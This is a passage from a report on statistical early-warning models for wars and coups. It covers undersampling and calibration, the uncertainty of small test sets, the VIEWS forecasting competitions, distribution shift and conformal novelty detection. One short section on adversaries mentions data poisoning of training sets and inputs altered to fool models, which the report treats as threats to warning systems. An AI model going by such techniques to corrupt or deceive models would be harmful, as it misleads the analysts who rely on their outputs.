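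The formula assumes that the model's scores are accurate for the data it was trained on. When they are not, the corrected predictions can still be wrong, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*. They used random forests, which average the answers of hundreds of decision trees, to predict wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They varied the sampling fraction and one technical setting, neither of which should affect the total number of fires predicted. After the correction, the highest total was still more than 40% above the lowest.

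The correction magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. In a simulation with s at 3%, two versions of the forest gave maximum scores of 98.4% and 95.2%, which the correction lowered to 64.9% and 37.3%.

Undersampling also discards data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on a dataset with 34 events among 2,417 cases, where balancing left about 50 cases for training. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set, because another sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was also half events, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing data from the effect of the false base rate.

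The best evidence is that rebalancing doesn't help models tell events from non-events. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tried three kinds of rebalancing on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None systematically improved the ranking of patients by risk, and calibration generally got worse. Developers often rebalance to catch more events, but they can usually do that by lowering the alert threshold instead. The damage to calibration is easy to overlook. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular rebalancing method, found no calibration measure in any of its 71 empirical studies.

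A developer can also recalibrate the model by using data kept out of training to learn a new way of converting scores to probabilities. Liu found that this worked well on average, but it uses events that the model could have learned from. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024), Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford show that one common method is suitable only if it would also have worked on a model trained with all the data. For most warning models, it is safer to train on all the data and adjust the threshold. Undersampling still makes sense when collecting the data is the main expense, and Singh's small-sample stock model kept closer to its tightest false-alarm limit than the full-data model.

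### How little a small test proves

Even a good model is hard to recognise when there are few events to test it on. Suppose a model detects all five coups in a test. Its measured recall is 100%, but a model with a true recall of only 48% would also detect all five about one time in forty (0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5%). The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true recall values compatible with the result at the usual standard, therefore runs from 48% to 100%.

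| Events detected | Measured recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The invented 50-country system caught 12 of 20 events, so its recall could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Its false-alarm rate is much more certain, at roughly 3% to 5%, because the test included 980 cases without an event. To show that recall is at least 90%, a developer would need to test the system on about 36 events without a single miss.

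These intervals assume that the events are independent. Five coups in neighbouring countries in the same year might be closer to one or two separate tests, which would make the real uncertainty wider. The intervals also fail if the developer tried many models on the same five coups and reported the best, since one model may have detected all five by luck.

Choosing between models is just as difficult. Mittermaier and colleagues used recent performance to choose between the regional and the overall model for each region. Their forecasts were worse when they based the choice on one or two years of results instead of three. They suspect this is because performance varied so much from year to year.

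### Remedies and what they assume

Every remedy for scarce data brings in information from somewhere else, so it is only as good as the assumption that the information applies.

Simpler models are less able to fit coincidences, but they can miss a real pattern that is complex. When Mittermaier and colleagues tried a basic logistic model for the first stage of their forecasts, it did two to three times worse on average than the tree-based ones. But they had millions of square-months to learn from. With only 20 coups, the simple model might well do better.

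**Partial pooling** is a compromise between one model for everywhere and a separate model for each region. It pulls each region's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where there are the fewest data. Suppose coups happen in 0.5% of country-years overall, but one region has had 1 coup in 50 country-years, or 2%. If the model gives the overall rate the weight of 200 country-years, it in effect adds 1 coup in 200 country-years to the region's record, and the estimate becomes 2 in 250, or 0.8%. This assumes that the regions are variations on a common pattern. If the region really is different, the estimate will be too low until more coups have happened there.

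**Expert priors** put specialists' judgement into the model as a starting point, which the data then revise. Vesco and colleagues used expert judgement in a related way, to correct death counts. They asked UCDP's own coders how far the true toll might differ from the recorded one. The answers implied that the likely toll was about double the recorded one for events with one recorded death, and about 30% higher for events with 100. The method assumes that the experts know something that is not in the data. When events are rare, a mistaken prior can persist for years because there is little new data to correct it.

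**Transfer** uses a related task with more data. The network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* is trained on three kinds of violence together: fighting that involves a government, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. One shared component processes the data for all three, and separate components forecast each kind. This assumes that the events being forecast share causes. Data on militia clashes may help a model identify fragile places, but they probably provide little information about how a general staff prepares an invasion.

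**Synthetic cases** are artificial events added to the real ones. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks two similar events and creates a new one at a point between them. If one coup followed a 10% fall in army pay and another a 30% fall, SMOTE might add a coup after a 20% fall. The method assumes that any case between two events would also have been an event. Liu found that the simple odds correction does not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the events look like as well as how common they are.

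Simulations can produce events that differ more from the past. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most data repositories hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while a standard model of conflict would ideally need tens of thousands. They propose a simulation, supplemented with synthetic data, that would run thousands of times to explore how conflicts might start. This could help analysts think of possibilities they had missed. But a model trained on the simulated wars would only learn the theory behind the simulation. If the designers assumed that troops always mass before an invasion, all 10,000 simulated invasions would begin that way, and the model would learn to rule out, with great confidence, an attack that began without massed troops.

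Simulated data are more trustworthy for questions about the method itself. Mittermaier and colleagues used such data to check whether their average lead of 0.007 points over the best simple benchmark meant anything. Without relying on any theory of why wars start, they invented a set of outcomes, made perfect forecasts for them and then spoiled a known share of the forecasts. Under conditions like those of 2018, each additional 10% of forecasts spoiled worsened the score by 0.018, so the lead was small but probably real.

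## How well do conflict forecasting models predict new outbreaks?

Mittermaier and colleagues built their models for a public forecasting competition. Such competitions provide the best open evidence on how well conflict models work. The organisers run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a joint project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). VIEWS publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The British, German and Canadian governments use these forecasts, according to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), but the VIEWS team rarely learns how, because the subject is politically sensitive.

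In an announcement of its forecasts for 2026, PRIO (2025) says that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This is limited evidence that VIEWS can predict new outbreaks, because major wars tend to last for years and the previous year's list of the deadliest countries is already a decent forecast. PRIO does not report how many countries that list would have correctly identified. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper about another forecasting model, gives death tolls for August 2024 to July 2025, the highest of which were in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. None of these places was at peace when that period began, so a model could have named all six without predicting a new outbreak.

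### Losing to a forecast of no change

In the first VIEWS competition, teams forecast how the number of conflict deaths in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers compared the teams' models with a forecast of no change anywhere. Most of the models did worse than this forecast on common measures of error (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. A few models beat the no-change forecast, and the organisers concluded that complex models trained on large datasets were the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths.

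A no-change forecast misses every outbreak, because it predicts that every peaceful place will stay peaceful. It still beat most of the competitors, because outbreaks make up a small part of the total score. In a district that stays peaceful, a model that predicts even a slight rise in violence is less accurate than the no-change forecast, which is exactly right. These small errors add up, because there are thousands of such districts for every outbreak.

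### A year of forecasts made in advance

The organisers of the second competition, the 2023/24 challenge, asked for a probability distribution over possible numbers of deaths instead of a single best guess. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts in late June 2024, using data up to April. The forecasts covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcomes.

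The teams also made forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as if they had only the data available before each year. These tests cover more wars but are less trustworthy. One team, Bodentien and Rüter, chose how many past months to use for each country by minimising the error on the test years themselves, which makes its forecasts look more accurate than they would be for an unknown year. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the plan the organisers posted in advance, describes this choice.

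Some teams forecast deaths for whole countries, and others for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East. In the historical data, 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months had no deaths. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome, so a lower score is better and zero is perfect.

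Hegre and colleagues also scored several simple benchmarks. The most important is called Conflictology. It takes the numbers of deaths in a country's past 12 months and treats them as 12 equally likely outcomes for each month to come. If people died in 3 of those 12 months, the forecast is a 25% chance of deaths. These are the country-level scores:

| Benchmark | What it forecasts | Average score, 2018–2023 | Score in 2022 |
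|---|---|---|---|
| Conflictology | The country's own past 12 months | 49.4 | 124.0 |
| World history | Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 |
| Zero | No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 |
| Last month | The latest known month, repeated | 158.2 | 131.0 |

Conflictology had by far the best average score, but in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did worse than a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. A few wars dominate these figures. Nine of the zero forecast's ten largest errors over the six years were in Ethiopia and Ukraine. The last-month benchmark's average is very poor because of 2023, when it scored 679 after assuming that October 2022's death tolls would continue throughout the year. A model's score can therefore depend far more on how well it predicts the intensity of one big war than on how well it predicts all the small outbreaks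 in the data.

### The results

The challenge closed in 2025. In the VIEWS team's evaluation of the full forecasting year, the models of Mittermaier and colleagues ranked first among all the entries for map squares. This result supersedes the provisional rankings that PRIO published in February 2025, in which Conflictology led for both squares and countries and these models came closest to it for squares. However, the final ranking compares the models with other teams' entries, and Mittermaier and colleagues do not report whether they also beat Conflictology that year.

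Conflictology led the February ranking for countries, ahead of 13 research teams. Two statistical models, one by Randahl and Vegelius and the other by Brandt, were just behind it. The ranking covered only part of the year, so the order at the top could easily have changed. Conflictology's lead is still striking, because it cannot predict an onset in a peaceful country. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, all 12 of its possible outcomes are zero, so the forecast gives an outbreak no chance.

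One version of the benchmark for map squares also counts deaths in the eight surrounding squares, so it can forecast some new outbreaks, those where a war spreads from a neighbouring square.

### The case for using only recent violence

Conflictology's success fits the argument for autoregressive models that Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) make in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. These models predict a variable's future values from its own recent values. In their tests across several countries, autoregressive models consistently matched or outperformed more complex models of conflict. Adding structural information, such as facts about a country's economy or politics, often did little to improve the forecasts and sometimes made them worse.

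They attribute this to the way violence leads to more violence. It comes in bursts, and armed groups react to each other's latest moves. A country's income or type of government changes slowly, so it can't explain why fighting intensified in March rather than February. For data that are mostly zeros with sudden bursts, they consider autoregression theoretically appropriate, not just a convenient baseline.

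The neural network in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* uses only the history of violence in each grid square and its surroundings. It still achieved a higher average precision, for all three types of violence it forecast, than the 2020 version of the VIEWS model, which also had data on protests, geography and other conditions.

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tested whether environmental and governance indicators improve forecasts of communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. They trained models on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020. The environmental indicators included rainfall, soil moisture and lost farmland, and the governance indicators included survey data on trust in local leaders. Each group improved the forecasts when the models had no conflict history, but neither made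 a real difference once that history was included. Running the same model twice often changed the score by more than adding the indicators did.

Mittermaier and Gottwick suggest that data on past violence already reflect the effects of causes such as drought. If drought has led to clashes, a model that already uses data on the clashes gains little from data on the drought. This is convincing where the causes have already produced violence. Where a drought has not yet led to clashes, the record of violence doesn't reflect it, and data on the drought might be the only warning.

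The average scores therefore support a narrower conclusion than Chadefaux and Schincariol's. Structural data add little to forecasts of violence in general, because most violence happens where it happened before, but they may still help predict onsets. An autoregressive model can't distinguish Switzerland from a country close to civil war if neither has had any recent deaths. According to their summaries, two entries in the 2023/24 challenge have limits of this kind. Bodentien and Rüter's model is built in a way that prevents it from predicting outbreaks, and Drauz and Becker's cannot predict any change of trend.

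### Why models that minimise error rarely predict onsets

Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, attributes poor prediction of new outbreaks to the way developers train and score their models as well as to the data. Onsets are so rare that correctly predicting one improves a model's score too little to offset the false alarms, so a forecast of zero still scores best for places without recent violence.

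The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, compares how deaths spread across an area over the past 12 months with the patterns in past conflicts, then forecasts the next six months from what usually followed the similar ones. Schincariol compared it with VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. ShapeFinder had the lower error in more than 62% of cases, although VIEWS was at a disadvantage because it was designed for forecasts up to 36 months ahead.

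Most of the improvement came from conflicts that were dying down, where VIEWS predicted too many deaths. Both models predicted far too few deaths in the conflicts that escalated most sharply, where the toll over six months was more than three times that of the whole previous year. They missed these escalations even though the conflicts were already under way and the models had recent violence to learn from. ShapeFinder can forecast deaths in a quiet square within a zone of recent fighting, but it always predicts zero outside such zones. VIEWS has no such rule but also predicted few deaths there.

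Scoring a full set of probabilities helps only slightly. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of 120 deaths, a forecast of certain peace gets an average ranked probability score of 1.2, while a perfect forecast of the 1% risk gets 1.188, which is better by only 0.012 points. If another team cuts its error for a large war from 1,000 deaths to 950, it gains 50 points, or about 4,000 times as much. A team that wants to win therefore has more reason to work on its forecast for the large war.

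Schincariol proposes judging models by their error in zones of active conflict and, elsewhere, by a separate measure that heavily rewards predicting an onset. The results would then reflect how well models predict onsets. But choosing the size of the reward would be as difficult as choosing an alert threshold, because both depend on how many false alarms one correct warning is worth.

### Results where violence occurred

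Mittermaier and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. For each country and year from 2018 to 2023, they ranked the forecasts from their main model and five benchmarks from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The table shows the average ranks for the main score.

| Forecast | All countries | Countries with deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| Mittermaier and colleagues' main model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Recent history of each square and its neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
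| Zero deaths everywhere | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Recent history of each square alone | 2.38 | 3.55 |

The other two benchmarks had average ranks of 3.91 and 4.24 in countries with deaths. Across all countries, the researchers' model ranked only fifth of the six because it always leaves a small chance of violence, even in the most peaceful places. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years. The benchmarks usually forecast exactly zero deaths there, which was correct, so the model came last in such cases. For anyone who wants warnings of onsets, leaving that small chance is an advantage, and the ranking across all countries is a poor guide.

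The better result in countries with deaths isn't evidence about onsets, because that group mixes countries where violence had just begun with countries such as Somalia, where it had lasted for decades. The researchers do not report the two separately. Their examples suggest that onsets are still hard to predict. In one square in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border, significant violence occurred although more than 99% of the model's simulated outcomes had no deaths. False alarms were typically in quiet squares near active fighting. The model identified the dangerous area but not which squares within it would have violence. It was also better at predicting where people would die than when.

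### News as a source of warning

Data on deaths cannot provide a warning before the first death, so predicting a new outbreak requires another source. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) uses newspapers. The "hard problem" is to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful countries, where the base rate is very low.

Mueller and Rauh started with more than four million newspaper articles, which no conventional forecasting model could use directly. They used a topic model to reduce the articles to a manageable set of numbers. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as words about elections or the army, and measures how much of the coverage each group takes up. A random forest then learned which mixtures of topics had come before conflict. Finally, they put the resulting risk estimates into a simple model of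 decision-making to consider when prevention would be worthwhile.

Unlike the indicators that failed to help in West Africa, news changes from day to day, so it can in principle help with timing, and it covers political tension in countries where nobody has been killed. Rauh told the University of Cambridge that newspaper text lets the model detect changes in low-level risk in countries with no recent history of violence. The team's forecasts include the risk of an onset, meaning that a country will go from no deaths to some deaths. Mittermaier and Gottwick found that conflict history outweighs everything else, but they also consider news and internet text among the most promising ways to improve forecasts.

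The 2023/24 challenge included a model by Mueller, Rauh and two colleagues that combined conflict history with 15 news topics. It was not among the leading models that PRIO named in February 2025, which is evidence against the idea that news greatly improves forecasts of death tolls. The result provides little evidence about new outbreaks, because even the model that predicted them best could have gained almost nothing in the ranking for doing so.

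Outbreaks are so rare that most alerts would be false even if the news contained a real signal. Some of the false alarms would be about countries that came close to war but avoided it. In the September conference paper *The Straw that Broke the Camel's Back*, Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked the difference between these close calls and actual outbreaks. The two are especially hard to tell apart for a model that uses news reports, because journalists may cover a crisis in much the same way whether or not it becomes a war.

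### From ongoing wars to onsets

Schincariol measured how much future violence a model could predict from recent violence alone. He drew zones around neighbouring grid squares in Africa and the Middle East that had conflict deaths during a 12-month period, then checked where such deaths occurred over the next six months. He repeated this for every month in about ten years of data. On average, the zones contained more than 90% of the later deaths but only about 75% of the squares where those deaths occurred.

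An aid agency can therefore use recent history to predict fairly well where most people will be killed. A warning analyst may care more about the quarter of violent squares outside the zones. Schincariol attributes most of these to onsets, usually with few deaths, but some may be places where violence resumed, because he left out isolated squares when drawing the zones. The missed events may not all be minor, even though they account for a small share of deaths. The zones did worst in late 2020, when war broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, after a period with very few deaths.

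Skill at forecasting ongoing wars thus carries over to onsets near those wars, where fighting spreads from one area to the next. Even there, the models identify the area better than the exact place or month. The public tests provide no good evidence that this skill carries over to countries that have been peaceful for years and are far from any fighting. News may help in those cases, but the competitions were not designed to test this.

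A forecast of few deaths is worth taking seriously in a country at war, because it reflects a recent record of violence. In a peaceful country, the same forecast may reflect only the absence of past deaths, and the model would probably have produced a similar one the month before an outbreak. An analyst who has other reasons to worry about a peaceful country should not treat the forecast as evidence against those concerns.

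## Why do models misread new behaviour, and can they detect that it is new?

A model can misjudge a peaceful country because nothing has happened there yet. It can also go wrong because the world has changed since its developers collected the training data. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives.

### Three kinds of change

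Sometimes the inputs change but their meaning stays the same. Voutaz reports that models that detect objects in thermal images from surveillance cameras perform much worse when the seasons change. In July the ground is warmer, so an image of an intruder looks different even though it still shows an intruder. Developers can often fix this by adding images from every season to the training data.

In other cases the base rate changes. If a ceasefire collapses and attacks become ten times as common, a model's probabilities will all be too low, even if every indicator works as well as before. Developers can adjust the odds much as they do after undersampling, but they need the new base rate, which nobody knows until several attacks have happened.

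Warning models have the most difficulty when the same inputs come to mean something else, which engineers call concept drift. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Azar Gat, 2024), published by the Israeli security research institute INSS, describes one such case. Egypt's army had held exercises along the Suez Canal for years, so when Egyptian forces gathered there in the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence took it for another exercise. They were preparing for the Yom Kippur War. The Soviet Union in 1968 and Russia in 2022 also disguised their preparations as exercises before invading Czechoslovakia and Ukraine. A model trained on the earlier Egyptian exercises would have had good evidence that the 1973 build-up was harmless. Retraining could not have helped in time, because the attack itself was the first example of the new meaning.

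### Confident mistakes

New tactics also cause problems for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. A classifier can only assign a case to the categories in its training data, and its probabilities for those categories must add up to 100%, even if the case fits none of them.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell military exercises from invasions, using past invasions that all began with massed tanks. The classifier gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The standard conversion, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If "exercise" scores 4 and "invasion" scores 0, the classifier assigns "exercise" a probability of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁰), or about 98%.

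Now an attacker prepares to use drones and saboteurs instead of tanks. There are few tanks near the border, so the classifier gives "exercise" a high score and reports 98%. Neither category fits, but the classifier cannot output "neither". With no tanks at all, the figure would be even higher.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used photographs to demonstrate the problem. They trained a neural network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal descriptions of the two overlapped heavily. A novelty test based on those descriptions had an ROC area of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a classifier that can separate exercises from invasions by counting tanks need not learn anything about drones.

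### Harmless novelty

Anomaly detectors make the opposite error by flagging new behaviour that is not a threat. If a phone company opens a new network in a border district and thousands of people change their numbers, a detector that has learned the old calling patterns will flag the district. It will also flag an army's annual exercise if the army moves it from September to May. In both cases the detector is working as designed, because the behaviour is new.

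Some detectors also flag familiar cases as new. A common method treats a classifier's uncertainty as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs that had more than one correct label because they contained several objects. The classifiers were uncertain between the labels, and the method could hardly separate these familiar photographs from new kinds of image (the ROC area was about 0.6). A warning model might be confused in the same way by a district that has a protest and a routine troop rotation in the same week.

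### Adversaries

People planning an attack have good reason to hide their preparations, plant false evidence and avoid the signs they know analysts look for, whereas seasonal changes in camera images are not meant to deceive.

INSS notes that large land attacks usually require forces and supplies to gather at the front, and that defenders saw these preparations in almost all the twentieth-century cases. An attacker can more easily hide what the forces are for. Suppose troops gather before 90% of attacks but in only 1% of quiet months. A build-up then has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the adversary starts holding exercises in half of all quiet months, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the indicator becomes nearly useless even though every build-up is still visible. A model retrained on those months would correctly learn to give build-ups little weight, which would help an adversary planning a real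 attack.

Attackers can also adapt to indicators that have become public. Russian field hospitals were reported on in 2022, so a future attacker might set up its own later in its preparations, or set some up as a bluff.

Other methods target the model directly. A *Policy Roundtable* from the Texas National Security Review describes data poisoning, in which an adversary slips bad data into the training set. An adversary can also make small, calculated changes to an input so that the model gives the wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the novelty scores that detectors gave to images altered in this way with those they gave to images of butterflies and handwritten digits, using a model trained on ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles. The altered images were the only ones designed to deceive a model, yet their scores were closer to those of familiar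 images.

*Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2026) is more hopeful about cyber security. It argues that AI helps defenders there more than attackers, because AI models struggle with creative deception but are very good at recognising patterns. This may be true of computer networks, where defenders see attacks constantly, but *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that wars offer far fewer opportunities for training. People planning a war can also devise the creative deception themselves instead of relying on AI.

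### Three ways to measure novelty

A developer who can't prevent these errors may still be able to detect when a new case is unlike the model's training data. One approach is to measure the distance between them. The popular Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each indicator normally varies and which indicators move together. If truck traffic and fuel deliveries usually rise together, a day with many trucks and few fuel deliveries is far from normal, even if each number is ordinary by itself.

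Detecting new behaviour by its distance from past data depends on choosing the right indicators. If an attack changes 3 indicators out of 300, ordinary variation in the other 297 can hide the change. Li and colleagues found that using only the most relevant features improved this method's area under the ROC curve by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they chose those features using examples of the new images, and nobody has examples of a new kind of attack before it happens. The best features for detecting one kind of novelty also made the method worse at detecting others.

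Another approach is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to match on familiar cases, where the data constrain them closely, and may diverge on unfamiliar ones. The weakness is that the models can only assign known categories, so they may all classify the drone attack as an exercise. Li and colleagues add that the uncertainty these differences measure shrinks as training data grow, even for inputs that are still completely new. In their experiment, more data made this measure worse at detecting novelty. Warning models for coups have the opposite problem, because their predictions may differ even on familiar cases when there are so few past coups to train on.

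Drift monitoring compares whole batches of data, such as this month's phone traffic and last year's. Monitoring the inputs doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but it would have missed the change in 1973 if the build-up looked like the earlier exercises. Monitoring the model's errors can reveal a change in what the inputs mean, but only after events have happened. If a model's recall is 90%, it has a 1% chance of missing two attacks in a row, so two misses would be a strong sign that something has changed. With one attack a year, getting that sign would take two years and two attacks without warning.

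When a monitor detects drift, developers can retrain the model or add a new one to an ensemble. Voutaz noted in 2025 that the field still lacked a comprehensive benchmark of how drift affects modern models.

### Conformal prediction

The methods above produce a novelty score but don't say how high a score must be to matter. Conformal prediction converts the score into a statement with a guaranteed error rate, whatever model produced it. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) reviews the standard version for novelty detection, which works as follows:

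1. Divide past ordinary cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the novelty detector on the training set.
3. Use the detector to score each of the n cases in the calibration set.
4. Score the new case and count how many calibration cases score at least as high.
5. Add 1 to that count and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value.
6. Flag the new case if its p-value is no higher than a chosen limit, such as 5%.

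If 2 of 99 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, the p-value is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, so the system flags the case. If the new case is ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top five. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the detector must stay fixed while it scores the calibration and new cases, or the comparison is unfair.

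The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability distribution. In practice, new ordinary cases must come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. If the calibration data are from before the phone network opened, ordinary weeks afterwards will have high scores, and the system may flag nearly all of them.

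A warning team can check this assumption by looking at how its p-values are distributed. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), a paper on detecting unknown particles, points out that p-values for ordinary data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the assumption has failed. The team could run this check every month on districts it knows were quiet.

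The guarantee also covers only false flags. It sets no minimum share of attacks that the system must flag, and an attack that looks like a routine exercise will get a routine score.

### How many cases the guarantee needs

With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1). For 18 cases that is 5.3%, so a system that flags only p-values of 5% or less could never flag anything. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 cases to be of any use.

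Even then, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With only 19 cases, about one set in seven would give an actual false-flag rate above 10%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calculates that a developer needs 1,806 cases to be 95% sure that the actual rate is within one percentage point of the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 is enough for most purposes.

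Watching many places at once requires even more calibration cases. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) warns that the size of the calibration set restricts detection much more when novelties are rare. Suppose a system checks 200 districts every week and uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the average share of flags that are false. If the limit is 10% and only one district stands out, its p-value must be no higher than 10% ÷ 200, or 0.05%, to be flagged. A p-value that low requires at least 1,999 calibration cases.

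It may be easy to find 1,999 ordinary weeks, although weeks from the same district are probably too alike to count as fully separate evidence. The shortage of data is more serious when the guarantee has to cover the events themselves. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) used conformal prediction to put a range around forecasts of monthly deaths in each country. The ranges were set to contain the true number 90% of the time.

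| Calibration method | All country-months | Months with no deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Separately for months with and without deaths | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The standard method's ranges contained the actual outcome as often as intended overall, but missed it in nearly half of the months when people died. Most months had no deaths, and the method's success in those months kept the overall rate high. Calibrating months with and without deaths separately fixed this but made the ranges wider.

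Randahl and colleagues had 23 years of data from many countries. For a 95% guarantee about coups alone, a developer would need at least 19 past coups for calibration, plus others for training. With five coups, a range would have to include every possible outcome to meet that guarantee.

Their main test also split the country-months at random, so months from the same war could be in both the training and test data. They acknowledge that exchangeability is a strong assumption for conflict. A single test that split the data by time gave similar results, though coverage was slightly too low at the extremes. This is encouraging for continuing conflicts, but it doesn't show that the ranges would hold for a new kind of war.

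### Results under more realistic shifts

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set each threshold for flagging an image as new so that 95% of familiar images were classed as familiar. Methods based on the classifier's uncertainty, including some of the most widely used, also classed more than 60% of new images as familiar on average.

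The results for text were worse. A language model that classified the relationship between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy received sentence pairs from two other datasets. At the same threshold, more than 95% of the pairs from one and more than 92% from the other passed as familiar. Since 95% of the familiar pairs also passed, the test barely distinguished new pairs from familiar ones. Part of this failure might be harmless, because one of the other datasets involved much the same task.

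Larger models are better at detecting new inputs, but the improvement with size is slow. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on images from across the internet, yet its internal representations of some new and familiar images still overlapped. Even a detector trained on examples of both had an area under the ROC curve below 0.95 on the hardest comparison, where 1 is a perfect score.

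A model trained with an "other" category can still fail to recognise new things. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines. Similarly, a warning model with an "other attack" category would probably recognise new attacks that resembled the examples its developers had thought of, but could miss others.

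Another approach is to estimate how far a model's accuracy has fallen on new data before the correct answers are known. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared 10 ways of doing this on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial blurring and noise, but none was reliable across all the complex real-world shifts.

Developers also can't rely on picking the winner of a public benchmark. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the subject matter. Mahalanobis distance did well when the familiar categories formed compact groups but got worse on the broad ImageNet dataset. *TASTE* (2026) also found large differences in performance between datasets and types of shift.

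Nearly all of these tests used images, for which researchers can collect thousands of examples of each kind of novelty. Developers of coup models can't collect that many, so how well novelty detectors work in warning systems is largely unknown. The image results are a reason to expect the detectors to miss many new cases.

### Why novelty is not threat

Even a perfect novelty detector would show only that behaviour is new, not whether it is a threat. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that detectors separated familiar images from new ones well, but their scores for very different kinds of new image overlapped heavily. When the researchers used the scores to identify the kind of new image, accuracy fell markedly. A high score for a border district could likewise result from a music festival, a flood or an invasion.

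The value of a novelty flag for warning depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate of flags before attacks divided by the rate in harmless weeks. If a detector flags 5% of harmless weeks and 5% of the weeks before attacks, a flag is no evidence of an attack, however strange the data look. Attackers who imitate routine activity could push the ratio below 1, so that a flag would be slight evidence against an attack.

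A 2012 Hoover Institution essay on the Cuban missile crisis quotes Cynthia Grabo: "While not all anomalies lead to crises all crises are made up of anomalies." The second half of the quotation gives analysts a good reason to look at anomalies, but it doesn't help them identify which ones are dangerous.

A novelty flag is more useful as information about the warning model. It means the model's score for this case is based on little relevant data. If the model gives a district a 0.1% risk and the novelty detector flags it, the analyst should stop treating the 0.1% as reassurance, but shouldn't automatically raise the risk.

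### Brenner's case against the end of surprise

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprises. He gives a shorter version of the argument in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

He first argues that models lack some of the data they need, because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on and because laws and secrecy rules keep datasets separate. Some of the data they do have are false, because adversaries plant disinformation, which AI makes cheaper to produce. The rest describe the past, and artificial training data imitate it.

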